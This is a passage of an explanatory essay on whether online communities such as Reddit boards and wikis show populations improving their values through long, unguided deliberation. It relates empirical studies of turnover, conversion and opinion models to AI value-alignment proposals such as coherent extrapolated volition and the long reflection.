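# What long-lived online communities reveal about unguided collective value change

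## What is being proposed, and why look to online communities for evidence?

An online community is a group of people who communicate on a shared site, mostly in writing, around a common interest or task. Some have lasted many years. Volunteers have been writing Wikipedia since 2001, and Reddit, which hosts many thousands of separate discussion boards, opened in 2005. Over that time, members come and go, rules accumulate, leaders are replaced or stay on, and opinions once held by most members become rare. This change is unguided in the sense that members argue, vote and enforce rules, but hardly anyone steers the group towards a chosen outcome.

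What happens to such groups is relevant to a family of proposals about artificial intelligence (AI). Under these proposals, people would first work out what they value, in some cases over centuries, and AI systems would then act on the conclusions. The outcome would depend heavily on what happens to people's values while they talk. Value change is a lasting shift in what a group treats as good, right or important, as distinct from a shift in its factual beliefs. For example, members of a nutrition forum who come to think that eating meat is wrong have changed a value, whereas coming to think that a vitamin does nothing is a change in factual belief.

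### Proposals to deliberate first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for giving an AI a procedure to find out what to value, instead of a fixed list of values. The procedure might catch some of the moral mistakes that a list written today would carry into everything the AI did.

The best-known procedure is coherent extrapolated volition. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so although Fred's decision is A, his "volition" is B, the box he would choose if he knew. Yudkowsky would have an AI make this kind of correction for all of humanity, including on moral questions. It would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and "had grown up farther together", and it would act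 where the predicted wishes agree. Agreement depends on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a weak and confused preference of 60% of humanity could lose to a strong and clear one of 10%. Where people's wishes could turn out quite differently, which he calls spread, the AI should leave the options open and wait.

Growing up together is the social part of the definition. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to model people influencing one another, rather than each person deciding alone in a padded cell, partly because he expected some of those social forces to make people nicer.

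In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano tried to define such a goal precisely. He imagined using detailed brain-imaging data from one person to define mathematically what that person would do in a simulated world with unlimited computing power. The AI's goal would be whatever the person eventually settled on. The AI would only have to reason about the simulation's likely result, not run it. Although the simulation starts with one person, Christiano expected that person to begin by creating pleasant surroundings and a community of fellow workers, copied from themselves or from other people. One reader objected that the founder would then have to keep the community productive and stop its values from drifting. Christiano did not think the scheme adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. He claimed only that it was, to his knowledge,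 the first precisely specified goal that was not obviously terrible. In a later version, he replaced the simulated person with real people kept safe by AI. Each person hands the judgement on to somewhat wiser people of their choosing, who do the same in turn.

Other authors would leave the work to the population itself. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill propose a long reflection, a safe period in which humanity works out its values before taking irreversible steps. Ord places it after humanity has reduced the risk of its own destruction to a low and stable level. *Long reflection*, a wiki entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, lists proposed lengths from centuries (Ord) to perhaps a million years (MacAskill). MacAskill has pictured ten billion people debating for ten thousand years. He would let AI systems supply arguments and thought experiments while people make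 the judgements, at least for a long time. Critics object that nobody could make the world that safe without first taking irreversible decisions.

MacAskill has since widened the idea. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very powerful AI, he defines viatopia as an intermediate state of society that is on course for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. The long reflection is one possible design for it. His provisional list of what a viatopia might need includes keeping many futures possible, helping people reflect on their values, and organising collective deliberation so that better arguments win over time. He also wants the arrangements to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, which is in some tension with the other aims because it would also make the arrangements hard to repair.

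None of this deals with the fact that people compete while they think. A country or company that stopped to reflect could fall behind one that didn't. Christiano proposes separating the two activities. AI systems would make money, fight wars if necessary, and keep their owners safe, while the owners took their time deciding what they wanted. Once they knew, they would direct their AI to use the influence it had gathered. If the AI systems did their job well enough, competition would hardly affect what the owners decided. Christiano admits that the separation is incomplete, because people need to talk to each other to deliberate, and the same conversations give them openings to mislead and manipulate.

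Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, wanted a method that engineers could build soon. *사회적가치도입을위한제안* (Leike, 2023), the Korean version of *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values*, begins with mini-publics, small groups of randomly chosen citizens who study a question, discuss it and reach a decision. A reasonably representative one costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, too much for the millions of small value-laden choices an AI has to make. Leike therefore proposes collecting difficult questions, such as how a chatbot should respond on a divisive topic, and paying people of varied backgrounds to deliberate on them with an AI assistant's help. He would record everything and train a language model to imitate each participant, given a page or two about that person's life and convictions. For a new question, copies of the model with different backgrounds would deliberate,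 and a voting rule or a search for compromise would turn their discussion into an answer.

Leike presents this as a concrete step towards coherent extrapolated volition, but it differs greatly because his simulated citizens represent people as they are now. When real people change their minds about values, someone has to record new deliberations and retrain the model, so moral progress happens at human speed. He also concedes that a democratic procedure can produce a silly result. He wants the AI to write neutral "Wikipedia-style" briefings for the participants, but notes that Wikipedia itself over-represents the views of the people who moderate it.

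In the newest of these proposals, *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment*, Zent, Khadar and colleagues (2026) argue that developers who want AI to reflect human values should work with established online communities. Developers usually collect one-off ratings from strangers with no stake in the matter and average them, and the average may fit nobody. An established community has a real setting, a history of arguing about its own priorities, and ways to settle disputes. Zent and colleagues suggest that developers treat its rules and guides as a first statement of what members want, then have members discuss proposed AI tools, and keep watching as their priorities shift. The position paper's worked examples are hypothetical. In one, members of a mental-health forum cannot agree on which topics are harmful, but do agree to attach warnings to posts about past struggles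 and to remove posts that encourage harm now. The proposal is far narrower than Ord's or MacAskill's, since a community's conclusions would guide only the tools that the community uses.

### The assumption they share

All these authors rely, to different degrees, on some version of the claim that a population left to deliberate tends to improve its values, or at least does not make them worse.

Yudkowsky states the strong version. One of his aims is to "encapsulate moral growth", because he thinks humanity's moral ideas have improved greatly over the last few thousand years. He wants the AI to run that growth forward until it finds the present-day customs that will horrify our descendants. As safeguards, the extrapolated population may reject some social influences as not worth modelling, and the process should shut down if people's wishes prove too chaotic to predict. MacAskill's version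 is conditional. In Forethought's essay, better arguments win only if institutions make that happen, which leaves open whether anyone knows how to build such institutions.

Christiano's and Leike's proposals rely on weaker assumptions. Christiano's requires that people who are safe and unhurried don't wreck their own judgement. Leike's requires that recorded deliberation is a fair sample of what people value, and that each new round of recording is no worse than the last. Even the testbeds proposal makes a milder form of the assumption when Zent and colleagues describe updated rules and wikis as a record of "legitimate change". An edited rule page looks much the same whether the change was legitimate or was imposed by a few people with the right passwords.

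### How much could bad deliberation cost?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about these plans for many years, thinks the assumption is probably false. In an exchange in 2021 he asked Christiano what share of the future's potential value humanity would lose by deliberating badly, for instance because people talk themselves into bad ideas and then have their AI systems fix those ideas in place. Dai's own estimate was more than half, "easily". Christiano guessed 10% from "easy" failures, which the wisest people now living could avoid, and a further 10% from "hard" ones. Perhaps half of the easy losses, he thought, would disappear under the discipline of competition. (Dai suspects that competition is what has kept human deliberation in order all along.)

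Both men were guessing, and they disagree largely because they have different expectations about recovery. Christiano sees little empirical support for widespread permanent backsliding. He says that insecure property and threats of violence played an essential part in many of the historical cases with a lot of backsliding, and that his plan would remove both. Dai grants that he has no direct evidence of permanent decline, which would be hard to get without seeing the far future, so he points to decline in the present. In policy debates where he lives, people had begun to weigh arguments by the speaker's race and sex. On the other side of politics, people close to him had become certain that the 2020 American election was stolen, and he could not talk them out of it. Dai asks what mechanism would make nearly everyone "snap out of" such states eventually, if that is what Christiano expects.

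Dai offers two mechanisms for the opposite. People adopt beliefs partly to signal what sort of person they are, as they do with clothes, so standards of reasoning may drift the way fashions do, in no particular direction. New technology can also upset old standards without anyone intending it, and he gives cable news and social media as examples.

A different commenter made another optimistic argument to Dai, that episodes like China's Cultural Revolution pass and the long trends that come with rising wealth resume, such as the end of slavery and the spread of policies against racism. Dai answered that a passing episode is enough, because a society might build a powerful AI during one and give it the values of the moment. This is lock-in, the fixing of values or institutions so firmly that later correction becomes impossible or very unlikely. Christiano has a similar concern, and names the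 ability to lock in a poor view as the main source of his first 10%. So it matters how quickly a community recovers, as well as whether it does. A recovery after fifteen years supports Christiano's view unless something irreversible happened in the meantime, in which case it supports Dai's.

Neither man had a count of how many groups that went wrong later recovered and how many did not. Dai argued from a few observations in one country, and Christiano largely from the shortage of known cases. Both kinds of argument are weak, and records of many groups over many years could provide better evidence.

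### Why forums and wikis

A forum is a site where members post messages in threads, usually sorted by topic. A subreddit is one of Reddit's boards, with its own subject, rules and volunteer moderators; its name begins with "r/", as in r/AskHistorians. A wiki is a site whose readers can edit the pages and whose software keeps earlier versions. An administrator is a member with technical powers to block users, delete pages or lock content. Zent and colleagues use "community" only for places where members share an identity and a set of norms, which are written or unwritten expectations about how members should behave. The developers who help each other on OpenAI's discussion board are a community by that definition, but the users of ChatGPT are not.

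The first reason to study online communities is that they keep detailed records. A historian of a village or a political party works from whatever somebody chose to write down. Wiki software stores each edit with its time and author, and the argument that led to the edit is often on a discussion page. A researcher can find the day a rule appeared, read the objections, and check whether the objectors were still active five years later. The records are still incomplete, because moderators remove posts, administrators confer in private channels, and the many people who read without writing leave almost no trace.

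Online communities also provide many cases to compare, whereas the Enlightenment happened once and can't be rerun. Wikipedia has more than 300 language editions, which run on the same software and began from much the same founding principles, and Reddit has thousands of boards under one set of site-wide rules. If similar communities end up with different values, that is a rough, real-world measure of what Yudkowsky called spread. If they all end up with the same values, the cause is more likely to be something they have in common.

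These groups also largely govern themselves. Members write rules, choose or put up with leaders, punish offenders and argue about whether the punishment was fair. Researchers can't observe this process in an opinion poll, and they can observe it only for a few hours in a laboratory group. Zent and colleagues place online communities at a "medium scale" of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of members, which is large enough for real conflicts of values but small enough for people to settle them by talking.

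The oldest wikis have lasted twenty-five years, far less than MacAskill's ten thousand. But they have already lasted as long as the shorter proposals would. Christiano's plan, for example, has people deliberating for ten years or more, possibly for a generation, and he doubted that they would get even that long. The wikis, however, had lower stakes, and their members could leave whenever they liked.

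### What the traces can measure

Researchers cannot look up a community's values in its database. They can look up behaviour, and each kind of behaviour has several possible causes.

The easiest thing to count is where people post. If the same accounts are active on two boards, a researcher can treat those boards as close together, then track how accounts move between boards over the years. This works for millions of people and doesn't require interpreting what they wrote. But it measures attention, so in its simplest version, someone who posts on an opponent's board every evening to argue looks like a sympathiser.

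Reading the text comes closer to measuring what members value. Researchers can have human coders or language models label posts by stance, such as for or against a policy, and track the balance over time. Sarcasm and private jokes cause errors, and a community's vocabulary can shift while its opinions stay the same. A more serious problem is that people write for an audience. They may publicly profess views they don't privately hold, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification, and members have good reason to do this on a forum where dissent attracts abuse. Posts may then show growing agreement because those who disagree have gone quiet. A few very active members can also write much of a forum's content, so a change in the average post may be weak evidence that the average member's views have changed.

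Rule pages are imperfect evidence of a community's norms, even though members wrote them to say how people should behave. Zent and colleagues regard the rules as negotiated trade-offs between values, but acknowledge that not all of them come from a democratic process. A rule can also remain after members stop believing in it, because nobody bothers to push for its repeal, and some of the strongest norms are never written down.

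Sanctions (blocks, bans, deleted posts, reversed edits) show which rules somebody is willing to enforce, but their number is hard to interpret alone. In another of their hypothetical cases, Zent and colleagues describe a question-and-answer subreddit where automatic removals of newcomers' posts suddenly jump. The same jump could mean that the filter is catching more rubbish or that it is removing good contributions written in unfamiliar language. The members know which, because they have noticed where the newcomers came from. Some arrived through Reddit's front page and would soon leave, while others came from a related board and might stay.

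Surveys are the only one of these methods that involves asking people what they value. They reach only current members who are willing to answer, which leaves out everyone who quit in disgust. Few communities have asked their members the same questions for a decade. Answers also change with the wording and order of the questions and with how tired the respondent is. Some of these changes are genuine, since people can revise their standards while applying them, but a single survey cannot separate them from noise.

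Suppose a health forum that once welcomed talk of an unapproved treatment now bans it. Members may have come to care more about safety and less about free discussion, which would be value change. They may care about both as much as before but have learned that the treatment damages the liver. The people who liked the treatment may have drifted away, shifting the group's average view without anyone changing their mind. Or two new administrators may have written the ban over the members' objections. The rule page would look the same in all four cases, so a researcher has to combine several kinds of evidence to tell them apart: the reasons members gave when the rule changed, whether the same accounts argued differently in earlier years, who enforced the ban, and who had left by then.

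## When a community's views shift, do members change their minds or does the membership change?

A community's average opinion can shift mainly because new people join. Suppose the members of a forum average 1.0 on a scale of how strongly they oppose eating meat, and a year later they average 1.46. Of the current members, 60% were already there a year ago and now average 1.1, while the 40% who have joined since average 2.0. The old members then account for 0.06 of the rise (60% of 0.1) and the newcomers for 0.40 (40% of 1.0), which is nearly nine-tenths of the total.

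Conversion happens when members who stay change their views. Turnover happens when new members replace those who leave, which can shift the group's average view even if nobody changes their mind.

Even the 0.06 may not be conversion, because the original average of 1.0 included people who have since left. If a third of the original members averaged 0.8 and left, while the other two-thirds averaged 1.1 and stayed, the remaining original members now average 1.1 even though none of them changed their views. A researcher can't detect this from yearly averages. Detecting it requires records of the same people at both dates, and the researcher has to remember that those people may differ from the ones who quit. Judging a group's history by the members who stayed is called survivorship bias.

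The distinction matters to the proposals for long deliberation. If a population's average view shifts only because its membership changed, the discussion may not have changed anyone's values.

### Reddit in 2016

The largest attempt to separate changes of mind from changes in membership is Waller and Anderson's *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms* (2021). The study covers all 5.1 billion comments posted on Reddit, by 34.7 million accounts, in the 14 years to the end of 2018. Reddit did little to personalise what users saw in that period, so people mostly chose for themselves which boards to join.

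Waller and Anderson measured the partisanship of subreddits from who commented where, without using the text of the comments. An algorithm placed the 10,006 largest subreddits in a 150-dimensional space, with two subreddits close together if similar people comment on both. To find the direction in that space that runs from left to right politically, they started with two subreddits that differ mainly in party, r/democrats and r/Conservative, and took the direction from one to the other. They then added the nine pairs of otherwise similar subreddits whose difference pointed most nearly the same way, and averaged all ten directions. A subreddit's partisan score is its position along the resulting line, measured in standard deviations from the average subreddit. The scores closely matched the political affiliations that some subreddits state in their descriptions (a correlation of 0.92), but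 the match between city subreddits' scores and the local vote in 2016 was much looser (0.39).

Each comment gets the score of the board it appears on. Polarization here is the average distance of political comments from the middle, in either direction. It stayed between 1.08 and 1.28 from 2012 to the end of 2015. It then rose sharply, peaking at 1.86 in November 2016, the month of the American presidential election, and remained above 1.44 until the data ended two years later. Far-left and far-right boards accounted for 2.8% of political activity in January 2015 and 24.8% at the peak.

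Few individual Reddit users moved far towards the political extremes within a year. Waller and Anderson compared each user with the same user twelve months earlier, counting only those who wrote at least ten comments in a month. Before 2016, between 1.9% and 3.3% of them moved at least one standard deviation towards the extremes in a year, and this share peaked at 11.3% in November 2016. In other years, each cohort (the people who first commented on a political board in the same year) usually stayed where it was or became more moderate. People who had been on the site longer were no more polarized than recent arrivals, which counts against the idea that Reddit gradually radicalized its users.

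The 2016 cohort wrote 38% of that year's political comments. Polarization across the platform rose 2.17 times as much as it would have if this cohort had arrived at the 2015 average, so the newcomers contributed about 54% of the rise and existing members about 46%. The newcomers' share of the rise was larger than their share of the comments, but it is easy to read too much into the paper's summary that individual polarization is "rare", since existing members account for nearly half of the change. Only one in nine of them moved a full standard deviation, but smaller shifts add up, and the average also rises if moderates leave or if members who were already extreme comment more.

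Every active cohort shifted at the same time in 2016, and the newer cohorts shifted furthest. The timing suggests a cause outside Reddit, most obviously the election campaign.

The word "newcomer" can also mislead, because the 2016 cohort includes people who had spent years on Reddit discussing video games and wrote their first political comment that year. Someone whom the campaign converted and who then began posting about politics counts as turnover in these figures. So a community can change entirely by turnover even when its newcomers were converted elsewhere, such as at home or in front of the television. Waller and Anderson looked for one kind of earlier conversion on Reddit itself, in which people reach openly partisan boards by way of boards that have a partisan membership but no political subject, such as r/watchpeopledie. In any month, at most 27% of those active on openly left-wing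 or right-wing boards had earlier commented on a left-leaning board of this kind, and at most 27% on a right-leaning one, so most people had not taken that route.

The rise in polarisation also came entirely from the right, the smallest of the three groups by volume. Among comments on right-wing boards, the average distance from the middle went from 2.12 in November 2015 to 3.55 a year later. Over the same period, it went from 1.60 to 1.57 on the left and from 0.58 to 0.57 in the centre. New users drove most of the rise as large boards such as r/The_Donald grew. A general theory in which discussion pushes everyone outwards would have trouble explaining why the left barely moved.

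These measurements track where people post, so visitors who come to argue still count as sympathisers. People who use a separate account for controversial boards appear as two people, and a banned user who returns under another name appears as a newcomer. A more serious limitation for this question is that each board has a single score for the whole 14 years. If a board's members all became more extreme together and kept posting there, the method would record no change. Waller and Anderson expect such boards to be exceptional, since most have a fixed topic, but a deliberating group might undergo exactly this kind of conversion.

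### Who was still on r/Brexit?

Reading the comments avoids that blind spot but introduces other errors. *Brexit Means Brexit* (Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues, 2026) covers r/Brexit, a board for arguing about Britain's departure from the European Union, from November 2015 to February 2021. It divides the board's 871,955 posts and comments into 27 periods, separated by political events such as Theresa May's resignation as prime minister. Of all users, 70.5% were active in only one period, and fewer than 1% were active in three periods in a row. The first figure would be lower if the periods were longer. Still, comparing r/Brexit's opinion in 2016 with its opinion in 2020 means comparing two largely different sets of people.

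To find out what users thought, Rizoiu and colleagues paid crowd workers to label about 5,000 submissions as pro-Brexit, anti-Brexit or neither, then trained a language model on these labels and applied it to the rest. The resulting classifier is weak, with a macro F1 of 0.555, where 1 is perfect and guessing would score 0.26. For each label, F1 combines the share of the classifier's assignments that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Macro F1 averages the scores for the three labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. The classifier got 78% of labels right, but always answering "neither" would have done as well, because 78% of the labelled texts were "neither".

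The labels determine a polarity score for each user in each period. The published formula simplifies to P/(P+N) − A/(A+N), where P, N and A are the numbers of pro-Brexit, neutral and anti-Brexit comments. A score of 1 is strongly pro-Brexit and −1 strongly anti-Brexit. A user with three pro-Brexit comments, one anti-Brexit comment and six neutral ones scores 3/9 − 1/7, or about 0.19. The formula gives odd results when there are few neutral comments. A user with nine pro-Brexit comments, one anti-Brexit comment and no neutral ones scores 9/9 − 1/1, which is zero. A user whose only comment is pro-Brexit scores 1, the maximum, whereas a user with one pro-Brexit comment and 99 neutral ones scores 0.01.

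In the raw figures, the people who left look slightly more extreme than those who stayed, because many leavers posted only once and a single partisan comment always gets the maximum score. After allowing for how much people posted and how many others they exchanged replies with, Rizoiu and colleagues found no significant link between the strength of someone's stance and whether they came back. Activity did predict a return, and a rise of one standard deviation in the number of comments was associated with a doubling of the odds.

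Survivorship bias still distorts the results. Of all active users, 42% took a side on Brexit, compared with 54% of those who returned, though the returners held their positions a little less strongly on average. So a researcher who followed only the returners would report that most of the community had a position, when most people who posted there showed none. The classifier's mistakes don't affect the figures for who returned, because those come from a record of who posted when.

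Rizoiu and colleagues conclude that the persistent users' opinions barely changed. A user's current polarity was by far the best predictor of their polarity in the next period. But it could predict well even if everyone's opinions shifted, just as a child's height at ten is a good predictor of height at twenty although everyone grows in between. Classifier error probably doesn't explain the apparent stability, since random mistakes would tend to scatter a person's scores, but a classifier that misread the same person's sarcasm every time could make their opinions look stable.

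Studies of persistent members also tend to miss people who left because they had changed their minds, and better labels would not fix this. For example, a Leave supporter who comes to regret that position may well stop posting on a board about Brexit, and would then appear in the data only as a departure. Nobody knows how many such people there are.

### Moving to another platform

The same confusion can arise with whole platforms. *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem* (Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues, 2026) compares political posts from around the 2020 and 2024 American elections on Twitter (now X), Facebook, Reddit and YouTube, and adds two newer sites, Bluesky and Truth Social, for 2024. It scores users by the news sites they linked to, from −1 for extreme left to 1 for extreme right.

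Between 2020 and 2024, the share of Twitter's news links that went to left-wing sites fell from 16% to 10%, and the share that went to centre-left sites fell from 48% to 34%. Twitter alone therefore seems to have moved right. But Bluesky's users in 2024 were strongly left-leaning, and when Di Martino and colleagues combined them with Twitter's 2024 users, the mixture looked much like Twitter in 2020. The pattern of which news sites attracted most engagement on Twitter in 2020 was also more similar to Bluesky's in 2024 (0.61) than to Twitter's own in 2024 (0.48). Di Martino and colleagues use the term "platform sorting" for people increasingly settling on platforms that suit their politics. They did not follow individuals from one site to the other, and they make no claim about what caused users to be distributed this way.

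The researchers could follow 6,786 people who were active on Twitter at both elections. Of those who leaned left in 2020, 96.2% still did in 2024, and of those who leaned right, 87.4% did. To see what chance alone would produce, the researchers simulated users whose scores shifted at random, by amounts that depended on how varied each person's links had been. In the simulation, 90.9% of the left and 88.1% of the right stayed on their side. Left-leaning users were steadier than chance would predict, while chance alone could account for the crossings on the right. But the test has only two categories, so a mild liberal who became a revolutionary would count as stable. The sample also includes only people who stayed on Twitter, a limit it shares with the data on r/Brexit's regulars.

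If everyone who disagrees with the majority moves elsewhere, a community's records will show growing agreement. Someone who studies only that community might attribute the agreement to good argument rather than sorting.

### What newcomers bring, and what they learn on arrival

In the example at the start of this section, the newcomers kept their average of 2.0 after they joined. Real newcomers might adapt to the group, and then turnover would have little effect on its views.

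Some evidence suggests that new members bring their habits with them. Fulay and Roy (2023), in *Outgroup Animosity Has Risen for Politicians, Journalists*, studied 67 million tweets and 30 million Reddit comments from 2010 to 2023 that mentioned an American politician or political group. They classified each one as negative, neutral or positive towards the people it mentioned. Hostility to the other side rose over the period, and each new cohort of users was generally at least as hostile as the ones before it. Among right-leaning Reddit users, hostility peaked between 2016 and 2020, mainly because of new users who joined r/The_Donald. It fell after Reddit banned the board in 2020, then rose again as r/Conservative and other boards played a larger part.

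Fulay and Roy also found periods of greater hostility among left-leaning Reddit users, from 2008 to 2016 and from 2020 to 2023. Waller and Anderson's line for the left was flat in 2016, but people can become angrier without changing where they post. Hostile language is closer to a value than a choice of board is, since it expresses contempt for a group of people, but it does not show what someone holds dear. The sample also consists of partisans, the classifier is right 81% of the time, and a tenth of users on Reddit wrote 52% of the negative comments.

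Voat, a site modelled on Reddit, is a more drastic case. Waves of users moved there after Reddit banned their boards. On Voat's general humour board, /v/funny, average toxicity (a machine rating of how abusive a text is) rose from about 0.10 in early 2015 to over 0.25 by 2018. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) describes a hostile takeover followed by a toxic equilibrium, in which the board survived and abuse became normal. Toxicity on Reddit's r/funny stayed flat over the same period, so a general coarsening of internet humour is an unlikely cause. The comparison doesn't show how much of the extra abuse came from the migrants and how much from older members who copied them.

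Under more ordinary conditions, newcomers do most of the adapting. *Quick, Community-Specific Learning* (Rajadesingan, Resnick and Budak, 2020) examines how political subreddits keep distinctive levels of toxicity for years while their members come and go. It considers several explanations: subreddits might attract people who already fit, newcomers might learn before or after their first comment, or misfits might leave. Learning before the first comment mattered most. People's first comments on a subreddit were already close to its usual level of toxicity, and differed from what they had been writing on other subreddits.

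Rajadesingan and colleagues also found that these newcomers remained as toxic as before on other political boards. The newcomers had quickly learned how to behave in one place. A norm can therefore survive a complete change of membership even if no one comes to believe in it, and a newcomer's good behavior is poor evidence that their values have changed.

In *Modeling Group Socialization in Online Communities*, Koshy, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether members and communities influence each other's language on 112 growing subreddits. They built three statistical models to predict the words a member would use. One assumes that members fully adopt the subreddit's language, another that they keep the language of the subreddits they came from, and the third that they mix the two. The mixture model predicted best, full adoption came next, and no adoption did much worse. The researchers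 take this as evidence that newcomers also shape the group, though less than the group shapes them. The evidence for newcomers' influence is thin, however, because the mixture and full-adoption models predicted almost equally well in six of the seven months tested.

A large influx of newcomers doesn't always change a community either. Koshy and colleagues cite earlier work on a handful of subreddits that gained many new users when Reddit added them to its default feed, but whose language didn't change significantly. They also cite interviews and case studies suggesting that newcomers can change a board when moderators do nothing to limit their impact. Voat's humour board may have changed because its newcomers arrived together, with habits they already shared. All of these language studies deal with how people talk, and some of the conformity just reflects the topic, since everyone on a photography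 board writes about light. Koshy and colleagues expressly exclude "more deeply held values" from their instructions for judging how much conformity a board demands.

### Do members stop changing as they get older?

Newcomers who learn a group's ways might keep learning as the group changes, or they might stop. *No Country for Old Members* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2013) examined this on two beer-review sites that had each been running for over ten years. The Stanford data archive SNAP lists about 1.59 million reviews by 33,387 users for one of them, BeerAdvocate. Each site had its own vocabulary, which kept changing. For example, a reviewer could introduce a beer's smell with the word "aroma" or with the letter S. The researchers tracked which expressions were normal at each date and compared them with what each member was writing at that point in their time on the site.

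New members gradually picked up the local language. Many then began coining expressions and taking up other people's. After that, they kept using the terms of their own generation and did not adopt later changes. According to *The speaker shapes the language and the language shapes the speaker*, a blog post about the study, the turning point typically came a third of the way through a member's time on the site, whether that was one year or ten.

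Members seem to stop keeping up with a community's changing norms when they begin to lose interest, and to leave some time afterwards. The turning point came later for people who stayed longer. If members instead became set in their ways after a certain time, it would have come after a similar number of months for everyone. That would have suggested that groups change by generations, with each intake absorbing the norms of its day and then holding on to them.

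Tan and Lee (2015), in *All Who Wander*, found less rigidity when they followed people across many boards. They studied 157,000 Reddit users with at least 50 posts each. These users kept trying new subreddits, about 2.5 for every ten posts, and adopted the language of each. This held even when the researchers excluded words specific to a subreddit's topic. So someone who is set in their ways on one board can still learn readily on another. Tan and Lee also found that users who would eventually abandon Reddit already behaved differently from the rest in their first ten posts. Such early differences produce survivorship bias, because if leavers are unusual from the start, the experience of those who remain is a poor guide to how the community affects people in general.

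Whether someone writes "aroma" or "S" has no moral importance, and people may give up a word far more easily than a conviction. It is therefore only a hypothesis that members' values follow the same life cycle as their word choices. Testing it would require repeated statements of moral opinion from the same members over many years.

### What this implies for a deliberating population

A population that deliberates for a long time could have a fixed membership, one that people join and leave freely, or one that new generations replenish.

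A group with fixed membership has no turnover, so any lasting shift in its values would have to come from members changing their minds. Christiano's simulated founder, working with a chosen group of colleagues, comes close to this if nobody joins later. The resulting values would at least belong to the people who did the thinking. The forum studies suggest that such shifts might be small, but they are weak evidence here because forum members who begin to doubt can leave and drop out of the records. In a closed group, the doubters would stay and their change of mind would be visible. Reddit's 2016 figures also suggest that outside events can move many members at once, and a sealed group would be cut off from most of these events.

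When people can come and go as they like, a discussion's conclusions will come mainly from those who want to keep talking. On r/Brexit, these people took sides more often than the rest. MacAskill's ten billion people would all belong to the deliberating population, but it is hard to believe they would all keep talking for ten thousand years. Any conclusions drawn from their discussion would be those of whoever was still taking part, not of humanity as a whole. Choosing participants at random, as mini-publics do, removes this bias at the start, but it returns if the people who drop out differ from those who stay.

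If a deliberation lasts for centuries, its members will be replaced along the way, unless people come to live far longer than they do now. The outcome then depends heavily on who joins and what shaped their values beforehand. Someone who wants a particular conclusion could recruit people who already hold it, which may be easier than persuading anyone. Turnover can still improve a group's values if the newcomers have better ones, but the improvement would come more from whatever shaped the newcomers than from the deliberation. The case for long deliberation would then need a separate argument that later arrivals will tend to be wiser.

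Organisers could tell these two processes apart by asking the same people the same questions over the years, including people who had quit. Leike's scheme could include this, since it already involves recording new deliberations whenever values change. If each round used only new participants, a shift between rounds could mean that people in the wider public had changed their minds, that different kinds of people had taken part, or both. Bringing back some earlier participants each time would help to distinguish these explanations.

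## What do models and laboratory experiments predict for a group that keeps talking?

Mathematical models and laboratory experiments avoid the problem of turnover by keeping the same people in the group, but they are less realistic. The models represent people as numbers, and participants in the experiments usually meet only once, for a task the researcher chose.

### Three rules for changing one's mind

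An opinion model gives each person a number, say from 0 (eating meat is perfectly acceptable) to 1 (eating meat is seriously wrong), and a rule for how that number changes when the person hears from others. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) note in their review *Opinion dynamics* that researchers often model values and social norms in much the same way as opinions. The models therefore apply to values as easily as to opinions, but only because they leave out whatever makes values different.

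The simplest rule is repeated averaging, known as the DeGroot model after the statistician Morris DeGroot. In each round, everyone replaces their view with a weighted average of the group's views, including their own. Suppose five people hold 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, and give each other equal weight. After one round they all hold the average, 0.44, and more rounds change nothing. Unequal weights can also produce agreement, but at a different value. If everyone gives 60% of the weight to the person at 1.0 and 10% to each of the others, the group settles at 0.72.

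Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's model adds people's attachment to their first views. In a simple version, each person's new view is *s* × (the group's current average) + (1 − *s*) × (the person's first view), where *s* measures how open the person is to influence. With *s* at 0.5, the same five people end up at 0.22, 0.32, 0.42, 0.52 and 0.72. Discussion has halved the distance between the two most extreme views, and further discussion will not reduce it any more.

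People can also differ in how open they are to changing their views. Suppose the person at 1.0 never moves, while the other four average all five views as before. The four reach 0.44 after one round, then cover a fifth of the remaining distance to 1.0 in every later round. Ten rounds later they are at 0.94. In this model, one stubborn person wins over everybody if nobody else is stubborn and the discussion goes on long enough. If the person at 0 also refuses to move, the three in the middle end up at 0.5.

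In the bounded-confidence model of Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause, people listen only to views close to their own. Suppose the same five people average only the views within 0.25 of theirs:

| Round | Person A | Person B | Person C | Person D | Person E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
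| 3 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Four of them settle at 0.3. E never hears anyone and stays at 1.0. If they listened to views within 0.45 instead, D would hear E in the first round and all five would settle at about 0.42. So a moderate difference in tolerance can determine whether a group unites or splits.

None of these results depends on who is right, because no term in the calculations stands for the truth. If the correct answer is 1.0, the only person who has it abandons it under equal averaging. Under bounded confidence, that person keeps it while the other four agree on a wrong answer. If the correct answer is 0.3, those four have agreed on the right one. Averaging does help when people's errors are independent and scatter evenly around the correct answer, because the errors then cancel out. But that benefit depends on the views people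 start with, and in the equal-weight example it all comes in the first round.

Some models include a constant signal that pulls on everyone. According to Starnini and colleagues, modellers interpret this signal as a charismatic leader or the media. Good evidence could be modelled the same way, but the equations would be the same for effective propaganda.

People who merely average their views will reach agreement whether or not anyone has learned anything. This is a difficulty for coherent extrapolated volition, in which the AI acts where people's predicted wishes agree.

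### A simulated forum

Averaging can't produce a view more extreme than the ones people started with, so modellers who want to explain extremism usually add a force that pushes people apart. Klingborg, Mavor and Stewart (2026) add one in *Strategies for preventing and reversing polarized online discourse*, which simulates 100 people posting in threads on two topics for the equivalent of several decades.

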